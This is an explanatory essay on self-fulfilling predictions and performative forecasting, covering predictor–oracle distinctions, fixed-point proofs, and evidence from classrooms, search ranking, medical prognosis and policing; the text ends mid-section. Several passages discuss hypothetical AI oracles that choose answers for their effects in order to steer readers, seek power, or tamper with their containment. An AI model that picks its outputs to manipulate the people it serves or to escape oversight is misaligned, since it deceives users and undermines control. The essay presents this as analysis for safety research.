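# Predictors and plan-giving oracles that change the outcomes they describe

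## What separates a predictor from a planner

A forecast can change the thing it forecasts. Suppose a forecaster whom the public trusts announces that a sound bank will fail within the month. Depositors worry about being last in the queue and withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so if enough depositors withdraw, the bank fails and the forecast turns out to be right. Sociologists call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Robert Merton, who popularized the term, defined it as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way, which then makes the false belief true. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes this definition.

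The same can happen with forecasts from AI systems. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a question-answering system that predicts a company's stock will be worth nothing in a week. If people trust the system enough, the company quickly goes bankrupt, and the system gets full marks for accuracy.

The bank story doesn't explain why the forecaster made the announcement. The forecaster may have misread the accounts, or may have seen that the announcement would make the bank fail and made it for that reason, say to win a bet. The depositors lose their money either way. But a forecaster who misread the accounts will withdraw the forecast after seeing the correct ones, while one who bet on the failure knew all along that the accounts were fine and may well look for another way to make the bank fail. Whether an AI system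 that only predicts or advises could be seriously dangerous depends largely on this difference, which is harder to identify in a machine than in a person.

### Predictors and oracles

A predictor is a system whose only output is a statement, usually a probability, about what is or will be true. Examples include a program that puts tomorrow's chance of rain at 70% and one that estimates how likely a borrower is to default on a mortgage. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a far more general predictor. Users would give it a statement in ordinary language, along with some context, and it would return the probability that the statement is true.

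An oracle is an AI system that answers questions and takes no other action. LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People proposed oracles as a safety measure because a very capable AI might do harm if it could act freely. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a "boxed" AI with a single output channel, and points out that even if the box is perfect, the answers leave it and people act on them. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had already examined ways of controlling such a system in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) restates their argument that isolation gives little protection if the AI's goals conflict with those of its users, and raises the question of why such a capable system would not tamper with its containment.

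A plan-outputting oracle answers with a course of action that people may carry out. A doctor might ask one for a treatment, or a minister for a climate policy.

A predictor differs less from a plan-outputting oracle than it seems to, because a user can get a plan from either. A minister who has only a predictor can ask, for each of a thousand policies, how likely emissions are to fall if the government adopts it, and then adopt the policy with the highest probability. The minister finds a plan by searching through the policies, although the predictor proposed none of them.

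### Agentic planning

A mere predictor lacks what Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls agentic planning. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) defines this as what a system does when it "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives", and relies on models of the world to do so. His central examples are human, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down.

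Carlsmith draws the line there because his report is about AI systems that might seek power over people, and the main argument for expecting this only applies to systems that choose what to do by looking at where their actions lead. The argument is that power is useful for almost any objective, since more money, more computing power and freedom from being switched off would help a system achieve nearly anything. A system that does not choose its outputs this way could know that money is useful and still have no reason to pursue it. Carlsmith claims only that harm without power-seeking should be easier to contain, not that all other systems are harmless.

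In this kind of thinking, a system uses a model of how its outputs cause outcomes, and selects the outputs whose outcomes score well by some criterion. Carlsmith does not require any particular algorithm, only that the system fit this description closely enough for people to use it to predict the system's behaviour. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, qualifies because it uses a model of the game to plan its moves. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling down hills do not qualify, although they reliably produce certain results. Carlsmith also warns that unclear concepts in this area are among the most likely ways for his whole argument to go wrong.

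Two of Carlsmith's clarifications matter for predictors and oracles. First, his definition does not require a system to have any particular set of opportunities for action, so a system that can only answer questions may still be an agentic planner. A person could place AlphaGo's stones on the board for it without changing how the program picks its moves. Second, a system may plan only after somebody gives it a task, and may plan for just a single action. An oracle could therefore plan while producing an answer and pursue nothing between questions.

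A system that generates plans is an agentic planner only if it does so in order to select outputs that promote its objectives. Carlsmith gives the example of a language model like GPT-3, trained to predict human-written text. If someone prompts it with a line announcing that an excellent business plan follows, the model writes one because that is the sort of text that comes after such a line. It can do this without preferring that the business succeed.

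These two remarks are compatible because two plans may be involved. One is the plan written on the page, such as a business plan, which an entrepreneur may carry out. The other is an unwritten plan to give that answer so that the reader will do a particular thing. A question-answering system is an agentic planner if it has a plan of the second kind, and it executes that plan by answering. A page of weather statistics could serve such a plan as well as a business strategy could.

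Carlsmith has since sharpened the distinction. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* lists the capacity for agentic planning separately from behaviour that planning drives. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith again uses language models as the example, saying that they might be capable of certain kinds of planning without a planning process driving their output. People, similarly, can describe how a burglar would enter a house without committing a burglary. Whether planning drives a system's output is hard to observe, because two systems might print the same business plan word for word, one because such text was likely and the other because of what the reader would do next. As Carlsmith remarks of models like GPT-3, we can't necessarily tell from the outputs which is happening.

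Not everyone accepts the distinction between predictors and planners. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, argued informally that every oracle is agent-like. As LessWrong summarises his argument, few of the things an oracle might believe are correct, so an accurate oracle must have some method of selecting the correct beliefs, and any such method is an optimisation process with a goal. The argument is part of a longer dispute over whether a "tool AI" could remain a tool.

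The premise seems true, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Selecting answers because they match the facts is different from selecting them for their effects. An astronomer who works hard to predict an eclipse is not trying to cause one. Yudkowsky's argument has more force in cases like the bank, where the facts depend on the answer. An answer about the bank can match the facts because it reflects the bank's condition or because it ruins the bank, and selecting only for a match does not obviously favour the first.

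### Influence, steering and carrying out an action

Influence, steering and carrying out an action are easy to confuse. An output has influence if giving it changes the probability of some outcome. That influence is steering if the system, the training that shaped it or the people who use it selected the output because of the outcome it brings about. The announcement of the bank's failure has influence however it came about, but it is steering only if someone or something selected it for its effect. The depositors, not the forecaster, carry out the withdrawals.

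A predictor can strongly influence people without steering them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 participants faced the same choice over five rounds while an AI predicted what they would choose, using a fixed policy that did not adapt to them. The predictions' accuracy rose from 50.7%, roughly that of a coin toss, to 59.2% because the participants drifted towards the predictions, not because the system learned anything. Someone who looked only at the accuracy figures would have concluded that the AI was learning about the participants.

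A predictor can also predict its own influence without steering outcomes. Bengio and colleagues distinguish honestly predicting what actions will lead to, including the effects of the predictor's own answers, from making predictions in order to bring something about. A doctor who gives a grim prognosis because it is true, knowing it will depress the patient, is predicting honestly.

Four systems show how these properties come apart.

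A weather forecast influences who carries an umbrella and which farmers harvest early, but it doesn't affect the rain. Forecasters choose the numbers they report to match what they expect the atmosphere to do, so they aren't using the forecast to steer events.

A published election forecast may change the result it predicts. Voters who think the race is over may stay at home, and donors may give up on the trailing candidate. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) examines the same effect in prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a public forecast. It argues that such signals can raise the odds of the outcome they forecast, but leaves how much they do so as an open empirical question. A forecaster who picks a number to fit the polls may influence the election without steering it, whereas a campaign that pays for the same number because it hopes to discourage its opponents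 is trying to steer the election.

A phone's route planner compares routes by estimated arrival time and displays the fastest. It selects the route for its consequences, so it steers, though only in the harmless sense that its user wants it to. Whether it is an agentic planner is less clear. One could say that early arrival is the program's objective, or that the objective belongs to the driver and the program only does the calculations. Carlsmith's definition does not obviously settle this. But the program rates routes on the assumption that somebody follows them, and it has no model of how drivers react to what it displays. This matters because, without such a model, it will not report an imaginary traffic jam to get a stubborn driver onto the better road.

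An oracle that chooses its answer for the effect it will have would do that if its model of the driver were good enough. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a simple version, in which an oracle is told to give whichever answer is most likely to come true. If it is free to choose the wording, it may choose wording that makes the answer come true. Although it only produces sentences, this system is an agentic planner on Carlsmith's account.

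| System | What its output influences | What picked the output | Who carries out the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | What people do about the weather, though not the weather | Fit to the evidence | The public |
| Published election forecast | Possibly the result itself | Fit to the evidence, unless somebody slants it | Voters and donors |
| Route planner | Which road the driver takes | Predicted arrival time, if the driver follows the route | The driver |
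| Oracle that picks its answer for its effect | Whatever its readers go on to do | The predicted effect of giving the answer | Its readers |

People carry out the action in every row, so the last column cannot separate the safe systems from the dangerous ones. It is also the easiest column to change. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes today's AI agents as a core that learned by prediction, joined to ordinary software that turns the core's text into commands and running code. Connecting the route planner to a steering wheel would make it part of a self-driving car, which Carlsmith tentatively does count as an agentic planner.

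### What did the choosing?

Can an output be dangerous when the system did not choose it for its consequences? If so, what selected it?

The people who use the system might have selected forecasts for their effects, as the minister did with the thousand policies, or training might have done so. Suppose that a company saves several versions of a forecasting model, publishes forecasts from each and keeps the version whose forecasts came true most often. If some versions make forecasts that tend to fulfil themselves, the company will tend to keep those. Its procedure then selects for effects even though no version evaluated the effects of its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues would forbid this way of choosing between versions for that reason. Designers could also tell the system which outcomes they want and reward forecasts that produce them, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes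 that this amounts to building an agent and giving up on the predictor.

The output may also have been dangerous by bad luck, without anything having chosen it. How plausible this is depends on the harm. Bengio and colleagues compare an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach to a needle in a haystack, which a process can find reliably only if it has some signal that it is getting closer. On this view, a long series of answers that fit together and end in someone seizing power would be good evidence that something had searched for them. Their safety argument covers only harms of this kind, and excludes both honest, uncoordinated mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. A bank run is easier to cause by accident, because one wrong forecast from a source that people trust could be enough to start it.

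## Predictions that make themselves true or false

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) gives the example of the Last National Bank, an imagined bank that is flourishing in 1932. A rumour that the bank is insolvent starts a run, and the bank fails. Merton says that it was solvent when the rumour began and would have survived for many years without it.

Merton uses a false "definition of the situation" to mean roughly a mistaken belief about what is going on. The phrase comes from the sociologist W. I. Thomas, who held that if people define situations as real, the consequences are real, even if the people are wrong.

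Merton mainly wanted to explain racial prejudice. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. Exclusion left many of those workers with few jobs except those employers offered during strikes. Some took these jobs, and the unionists counted this as proof that they had been right. To show that exclusion came first, Merton points out that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where unions had started to admit Black members. He calls this pattern a "reign of error" because the prophet can always cite what happened as evidence that he was right from the start.

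### Whether the prophecy has to begin false

Merton's definition fits the rumour well, because "The bank is insolvent" is a claim about the present that was false when people first repeated it. The definition fits a forecast less well. If someone announces that a bank will fail within the month, and it does, it's strange to say that the announcement was false at first. The false claim is a different one, that the bank would have failed without the announcement.

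King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, drop the requirement that the prediction start out false. On their account, a prediction is self-fulfilling if somebody finds it credible enough to use and using it brings about the predicted outcome, even if nobody publishes it. For example, a teacher who privately expects a pupil to do well may mark the pupil's essays generously, so the expectation produces the high mark.

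King and Mertens's account also covers prophecies that cause outcomes that would have happened anyway. Suppose a bank has made so many bad loans that it would have closed by the end of the month, but a forecast of its failure starts a run that closes it on the tenth. They call such a prophecy "operative" and compare it to a careless bonfire that starts a forest fire shortly before lightning would have. They call a prophecy "transformative" if the outcome would not have happened without it, as with Millingville's bank.

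They exclude predictions that guarantee an outcome without causing it. Suppose a regulator reads the forecast and resolves to shut the bank on the last day of the month, but the bank collapses from its bad loans on the tenth. The forecast made failure certain but did not contribute to the failure that occurred.

King and Mertens seem right to separate whether a prediction was true beforehand from whether it had any effect. The first question still matters for judging the harm, since ruining a sound bank is much worse than closing a doomed one three weeks early. But it is often harder to answer, because it depends on what would have happened if nobody had used the prediction.

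### Predictions that defeat themselves

A prediction can also make itself false. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. Merton calls this a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote but does not discuss it further.

The philosopher Karl Popper coined the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2009) lists it as a new name for Merton's concept, but Popper's term is broader, since it also covers the traffic forecast. In the Greek myth, an oracle warns Laius that his son will kill him. Laius abandons the child, who grows up without knowing his parents and later kills Laius in a fight on the road, unaware that he is his father. The prophecy came true because Laius believed it and tried to prevent it. So one can't tell just from what its hearers want whether a prediction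 will make itself true or false.

Merton thought that only in human affairs could predictions make themselves true or false, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. Popper held a similar view for a time, but later decided that expectations could play such a role in biology too. Computers, unlike comets, can respond to predictions, which is another reason to doubt Merton's boundary. King and Mertens describe a program that predicts a shopper's interest in a product and a second program that shows the advertisement, with no person in between.

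### Whether a public forecast can be right

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in his 1928 thesis that if people react to forecasts, a published forecast of their behaviour may be accurate only by luck. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises his reasoning that an authoritative economic forecast will change what people do, and so change the economy it was about. Morgenstern concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make forecasting possible.

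A forecaster might try to allow for people's reaction to the forecast. Suppose a traffic service plans to announce a 20% chance of a jam on a bridge, but calculates that the announcement would attract enough drivers to raise the chance to 80%. If it announced 80% instead, drivers would stay away and the chance would fall to 20%, so each correction would require another. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction*, a later reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, identify this infinite regress as the original reason for thinking that correct public prediction might be impossible.

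The regress does not rule out an accurate announcement. In the example, the true chance of a jam is always one minus the announced chance, so if the service announces 50%, the chance is 50%. The back-and-forth corrections skipped that value.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that under a fairly mild condition there is always a public prediction that comes true even after people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani, who wrote about prices, distinguished public predictions from private ones, which nobody hears and which therefore change nothing. Simon wrote about elections, where a poll may help the leader because voters join the winning side (the bandwagon effect) or help the candidate who is behind (the underdog effect).

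The argument uses a reaction function, f, where f(p) is an event's actual probability once people have heard a forecaster announce the probability as p. For the bridge, f(p) = 1 − p. For an eclipse, f is constant because the announcement does not affect whether the eclipse happens. An announcement is accurate if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f.

To see why a fixed point exists, we can plot the reaction function in a square with sides of length one, with the announced probability on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis. The function is a curve from the left side of the square to the right side. The two probabilities are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so the forecaster needs a point where the curve meets this diagonal.

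On the left side of the square, the announced probability is zero and the resulting probability can't be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. On the right side, the announced probability is one and the resulting probability can't be higher, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. If the curve has no gaps, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's version of this as a challenge to connect the two sides without lifting the pencil or touching the diagonal.

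Let g(p) = f(p) − p. Then g(0) is at least 0 and g(1) is at most 0, so if f is continuous, g(p) = 0 for some p from 0 to 1 by the intermediate value theorem. When a forecast covers more than two outcomes, p becomes a list of probabilities and a simple curve no longer describes the reaction. In that case, by Brouwer's fixed point theorem, any continuous function from the set of possible lists to itself leaves at least one list unchanged.

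This refutes the claim that public prediction is impossible in principle. It does not help a forecaster who doesn't know how people will react, and it does not show whether there is only one accurate announcement or whether any accurate announcement is good for the people concerned.

### The condition of continuity

The proof also fails if the curve has a gap. Suppose that drivers ignore any forecast below 50% but all avoid the bridge when the forecast is 50% or higher, so that the chance of a jam is 90% in the first case and 10% in the second. Then no forecast is accurate. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics, citing Richard Henshel's work, think real social reactions are so rarely continuous that the theorem hardly ever applies. It also reports that the theorem has survived several attacks on its logic and mathematics.

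Henshel's objection is stronger for some reactions than for others. One depositor may withdraw everything when the forecast reaches 30%, but a large crowd with many different thresholds will react fairly smoothly. A rule that requires every pension fund to sell at the same credit rating would cause a sudden jump in sales.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, took up Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

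Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster does not need continuity and can find the forecasts efficiently, which the 1954 papers had not shown. The forecaster does not need to know the reaction function. It can publish forecasts, observe what happens and adjust, using an algorithm designed to stay accurate on average even if an opponent picks the outcomes. The average error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations.

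Perdomo's result relies on forecasters choosing their announcements partly at random. It also judges accuracy by a chosen set of tests, which may be coarse or fine. In the bridge example with the gap, the service could toss a coin each day and announce 49% or 50%. Jams would occur on 90% of the days when it announced 49% and on 10% of the days when it announced 50%. That is about half of all days, so the forecasts would look accurate over a year. But a driver who separated the 49% days from the 50% days would find the forecasts badly wrong on both kinds of day. So Morgenstern was wrong about what is possible on average, but a forecaster may still be unable to give an accurate figure on a given day.

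### Three accurate forecasts of one bank run

Even where accurate forecasts exist, there may be too many of them. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a probability p, the true probability becomes

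f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The announcement is accurate when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, because the part of the formula after the first p is then zero. If the newspaper announces a 10% chance of a run, the chance is 10%, and the same is true for 60% and 90%.

Suppose the newspaper covers many banks like this one and gives the same figure for all of them. Each month it forecasts that the share of banks suffering runs will be the same as the month before, which is reasonable if one ignores the reaction to the forecast. If the first figure it publishes is 50%, about 47.6% of the banks suffer runs, since f(0.5) = 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.4 × (−0.1) × (−0.4) = 0.476. The newspaper publishes 47.6% the next month, and 44.6% suffer runs. If the first figure is 70%, the share rises to 71.8% and then to 73.8%.

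| Months after the opening figure | Figure after opening at 50% | Figure after opening at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 47.6% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 73.8% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 80.3% |
| 8 | 16.6% | 85.8% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 88.0% |

The first series approaches 10% and the second approaches 90%. Between 10% and 60% the curve lies below the diagonal, so each announcement turns out a little too high and the newspaper revises it downwards. Between 60% and 90% the curve lies above the diagonal, so the newspaper revises its announcements upwards.

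Close to a fixed point, each month's revision multiplies a figure's distance from that point by roughly the slope of the curve there, so the slope determines whether small errors shrink or grow. At 0.1 the slope is 0.4, so a figure that is one percentage point off will be about 0.4 points off a month later. At 0.9 the slope is 0.64, so errors also shrink, but more slowly. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so errors grow by more than a fifth every month. The newspaper could announce exactly 60% for ever and be right, but a few more bank runs than expected would send its figures towards 90%, and a few fewer would send them towards 10%.

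Negative slopes work the same way, except that the figure overshoots. The first bridge example has a slope of −1, so its corrections went back and forth without getting any closer to 50%.

A forecast can have several fixed points only if it strongly influences the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues note that there is only one fixed point if any change in the announced probability changes the true probability by at most some fixed fraction, less than one, of that change. The bank example breaks this condition around 0.6, where a small rise in the forecast prompts enough withdrawals to raise the true risk by more than the forecast rose.

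Accuracy alone does not determine how many banks suffer runs. An honest forecaster who knows the reaction function perfectly has three correct answers, and choosing between the lowest and the highest determines whether one bank in ten suffers a run or nine in ten. Economists encountered a similar problem in the 1980s with "sunspot" equilibria, in which an irrelevant event moves the economy because people expect it to. Scoring forecasters does not remove the problem, although a common accuracy score favours confident forecasts that come true and so would give them a reason to avoid 60%.

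Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, regards this multiplicity as the main danger of self-fulfilling forecasts from AI. In his example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that figure correct. Heitzig argues that by picking one, the oracle makes a decision about her company on grounds not given in her question, and that a capable system might learn to use this freedom for its own ends. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead.

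Heitzig is right that something has to select the answer, but it need not be the oracle. The newspaper that republishes last month's figure never compares 10% with 90%, and probably doesn't know that both are available. Its first figure determines which of the two it ends up publishing. The newspaper therefore influences the outcome without steering it, provided that nobody chose the first figure for its effect. But an owner who wanted the banks to fail would only have to choose that figure, and every later forecast would follow from the data.

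### What is wrong with a true prediction

King and Mertens think that the outcome of a self-fulfilling prediction matters, but that there is also something wrong with how the prediction comes true. Suppose a low credit score makes loans so expensive that a borrower goes bankrupt. The bankruptcy is bad, but it would be just as bad if the lender had caused it in some other way, so their objection to how the prediction came true is a separate one.

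They begin with the process mistake, their term for treating something as fixed when one's own use of a prediction affects it. The lender and the credit agency both treat the borrower's risk of default as a fact about the borrower. If asked to justify the bankruptcy, the agency can reply that it only made a prediction, and the lender that it only relied on one. Both may be sincere, but nobody takes responsibility for the result.

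Forecasting mistakes ordinarily show up when the forecast turns out wrong. King and Mertens show how this check can fail by imagining police captains who receive daily predictions of where crime will be high. A software fault has made the predictions essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas, where they record more crime because there are more of them to notice it. After a month she finds that the predictions were largely right and trusts them more. A second captain uses the predictions only to share out the difficult patrols fairly, without changing how many officers go to each area. She finds no more crime in the predicted areas than elsewhere and realizes that something is wrong. A third sends officers away from the predicted areas to spare them stress. Her officers record little crime there, so she also learns that the predictions failed.

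The first captain checked the predictions against the records, but the check was worthless because her own patrols had produced those records. The problem gets worse if the software then learns from the records, because its next predictions will repeat the pattern her patrols created. King and Mertens say that a controlled comparison, in which nobody uses the predictions in some areas, could expose the fault, but that people often need to act before anyone can run one.

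They also describe a case in which nobody makes a process mistake at first. Doctors test a patient in a coma and predict a poor outcome, so they withdraw life support and the patient dies. The doctors know that their decision will help fulfil the prediction, and they may be acting in the patient's interests. But they can't learn from the death whether the test was reliable, because they will never find out how the patient would have fared on life support. If they trust the test more after many such deaths, they are making the same error as the first captain.

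A better check would have shown that the police predictions were bad. But a newspaper that has settled on a forecast of 90% may have made no error. Its figure matches the share of banks that suffer runs month after month, and a more careful count would only confirm it. Judging by the newspaper's records, a forecast of 10% would look like a lie, but it would be true of any bank if the newspaper published it about that bank.

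This gives a predictor a reason to choose the better fixed point on purpose. King and Mertens doubt that a fully informed group could do so and still be making a prediction. They argue that if everyone knows a number was chosen to bring about an outcome, it is a step towards shaping the future and no longer an attempt to describe it. They may be right that it should not be called a prediction, but in the bank example the number could still be accurate. Suppose the newspaper announces 10% and explains that it chose the lowest of the three correct figures. As long as the explanation does not change how depositors react, the chance of a run is 10%, and they can rely on that figure even though the newspaper used it to steer them.

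## Measured effects of predictions on outcomes

Oesterheld and colleagues chose the reaction function for their imaginary newspaper to make a mathematical point, so it doesn't show how strongly real people react to predictions. The strength of the reaction matters because a forecast has several fixed points only if the reaction is strong. Researchers have measured reactions directly by randomly varying predictions in classrooms, in mock elections and on search pages. Hospitals and police forces are harder to study because the prediction also shapes the records that people later use to check it. Most of the evidence about them comes from models and simulations.

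### Teachers, voters and web searches

Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson ran the best-known experiment, which they described in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968). They gave the pupils of an American elementary school an intelligence test and told the teachers that it could identify children who were about to "bloom". They then gave the teachers the names of about a fifth of the pupils, whom they had actually chosen at random. Eight months later these children had gained about 12 IQ points and the others about 8.

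The teachers' beliefs were the only systematic difference between the two groups, so the design is good. The result is less certain, because most of the difference in outcomes came from the first two grades, which contained only 19 of the named children, and critics argued that the test was unreliable at that age.

In *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2005), Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed the research that followed and concluded that the effect is real but usually small. If a teacher's expectation of a pupil rises by one standard deviation, the pupil's results rise by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The effect tends to fade over the years, though it may be larger for pupils from stigmatized groups. Teachers' expectations predict results mainly because teachers judge their pupils accurately. An effect of this size is far too weak to produce runaway forecasts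 like the newspaper's. A pupil whose teacher expects too much will do a little better, but the results the next teacher sees will overstate the pupil's ability by less than the first teacher's expectation did.

An election forecast could make the outcome it predicts either more or less likely. Before the American presidential election of 2016, prominent forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a chance of winning that ranged from about 70% to 99%. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found that a stated chance of winning makes people more certain of the result than a forecast of vote shares does. A candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have close to a 90% chance of winning, and some people confuse the two numbers. In a game played for small sums of money, participants could pay to vote for their side, and fewer did so when the forecast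 heavily favored one side.

Westwood and colleagues observed people reacting to forecasts, but only in a game. For real elections, they used survey data. People who expected a decisive result in 2016 were less likely to report voting, but they may also have already cared less about politics. Lower turnout changes who wins only if it affects one side more than the other. Westwood and colleagues suspect that it mostly affects the side that is ahead, in which case publishing a confident forecast makes it slightly less likely to come true.

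Web search provides a cleaner measurement. A search engine predicts which page a user wants and puts it at the top. Users tend to click on the top result, partly because it suits them and partly because it is at the top. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) separated these causes with a browser extension that 85 volunteers installed. Over five months, the extension rearranged their search results at random before the page appeared, for example by swapping the first two. The change took about 40 milliseconds, and people in an early test round did not seem to notice it. The experiment collected 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

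Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down by one. It lost more than half of its clicks when the extension moved it down by two. Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. But Google's original first result received more clicks in that position than other results did, so the ranking also reflected what users wanted.

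The experiment estimates what Hardt and colleagues had earlier named performative power. This is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause by acting differently. Let a₀ be what the platform does now and a be some alternative open to it. Let z be the outcome of a search, in this case 1 if the user clicks on the usual first result and 0 otherwise. Then

performative power = the maximum, over all alternatives a, of the average over searches of |z(a₀) − z(a)|.

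Swapping the first two results lowered the first one's click rate by 19 percentage points, so Google's performative power over these searches was at least 0.19. Moving the first result down two places raised that bound to 0.27. Both figures are lower bounds because Google may have a more effective way to steer users than the changes tested. Performative power measures how much a platform could steer its users, whether or not it ever does so.

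Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had in mind a 2017 case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion because Google had moved rival price-comparison sites down its results and displayed its own service in prominent boxes. In their experiment, on searches where such boxes appeared, moving the first result down one place, combined with the effect of boxes and advertisements, cut its clicks by 66%. They estimated that Google could redirect about 30% of the traffic of a hypothetical site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, 70% of them while it ranks first or second.

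The 66% figure comes from only about 3% of the recorded clicks, and the researchers had contacted the volunteers personally or by email, so the exact numbers may not hold for the public. The experiment also measured only how ranking affected clicks, not whether those clicks improved a page's later ranking.

### Medical prognosis

As with King and Mertens's coma patient, doctors who act on a prognosis may help to fulfil it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can hurt patients while the model seems to become more accurate. In the paper's example, a medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and it stops treating people with poor predictions, who are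 the ones with fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from exactly the patients who benefited from it.

In an invented example, the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When it gave all of them radiotherapy, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group survived for six months, and the model learned these rates. If the centre follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from the fast group, only 30 of that group survive. The slow group still receives radiotherapy and does as well as before, so total deaths rise from 80 to 100.

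Researchers often judge such a model by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the model gives a better prognosis to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, although the model has not changed. The gap between the groups has widened, which makes it easier to tell who will survive.

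van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this was no accident of the numbers. If a hospital used to treat everybody, the treatment never makes anyone worse off, and the hospital now reserves it for patients with good predictions, the AUC cannot fall. This holds even if the model was a poor one to begin with.

The opposite mistake is possible too. Suppose a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack, and doctors give them drugs that work. The high-risk group then has fewer heart attacks, the gap between the groups narrows and the AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it for having saved people. What a change in AUC means depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now:

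| Treated before | Treated now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good prognosis | The model did harm | The model did good |
| No one | Patients with a good prognosis | The model did good | The model did harm |
| Everyone | Patients with a poor prognosis | The model did good | The model did harm |
| No one | Patients with a poor prognosis | The model did harm | The model did good |

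Another common check, calibration, would detect the problem with the radiotherapy model, at least for a while. A model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 50% chance of survival, about half survive. The centre's model gives the fast group a 50% chance, but only 30% of them now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated only if following it made no difference to any group's outcomes. But the heart-attack model would also lose its calibration, so losing it does not by itself show that a model is harmful.

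Researchers check calibration much less often than AUC. When a model's performance declines, the standard advice is to update it with recent data. If the medical centre followed this advice, the new model would predict a 30% chance of survival for the fast group. It would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.70, and the centre would keep refusing those patients a treatment that would have saved some of them.

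Van Amsterdam and colleagues' results come from proofs and simulations, not real patients. In the simulations, they found harmful models with ordinary treatment effects, including some whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. Their proofs cover only two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. However, doctors do use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid treating people for whom they expect treatment to be futile, which is the sort of practice the researchers worry about.

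Intensive care could have the same problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The rule might exclude people who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital would not find out, because it would not have treated any of them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) presents this obstacle to learning as the core problem.

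### Predictive policing

King and Mertens's police captains were imaginary, but the Los Angeles police and other American forces used a real program of this kind, PredPol. It assumes that each crime, like an earthquake, makes others nearby more likely for a time. It learns from recorded incidents, so strictly speaking it predicts where people will record crime.

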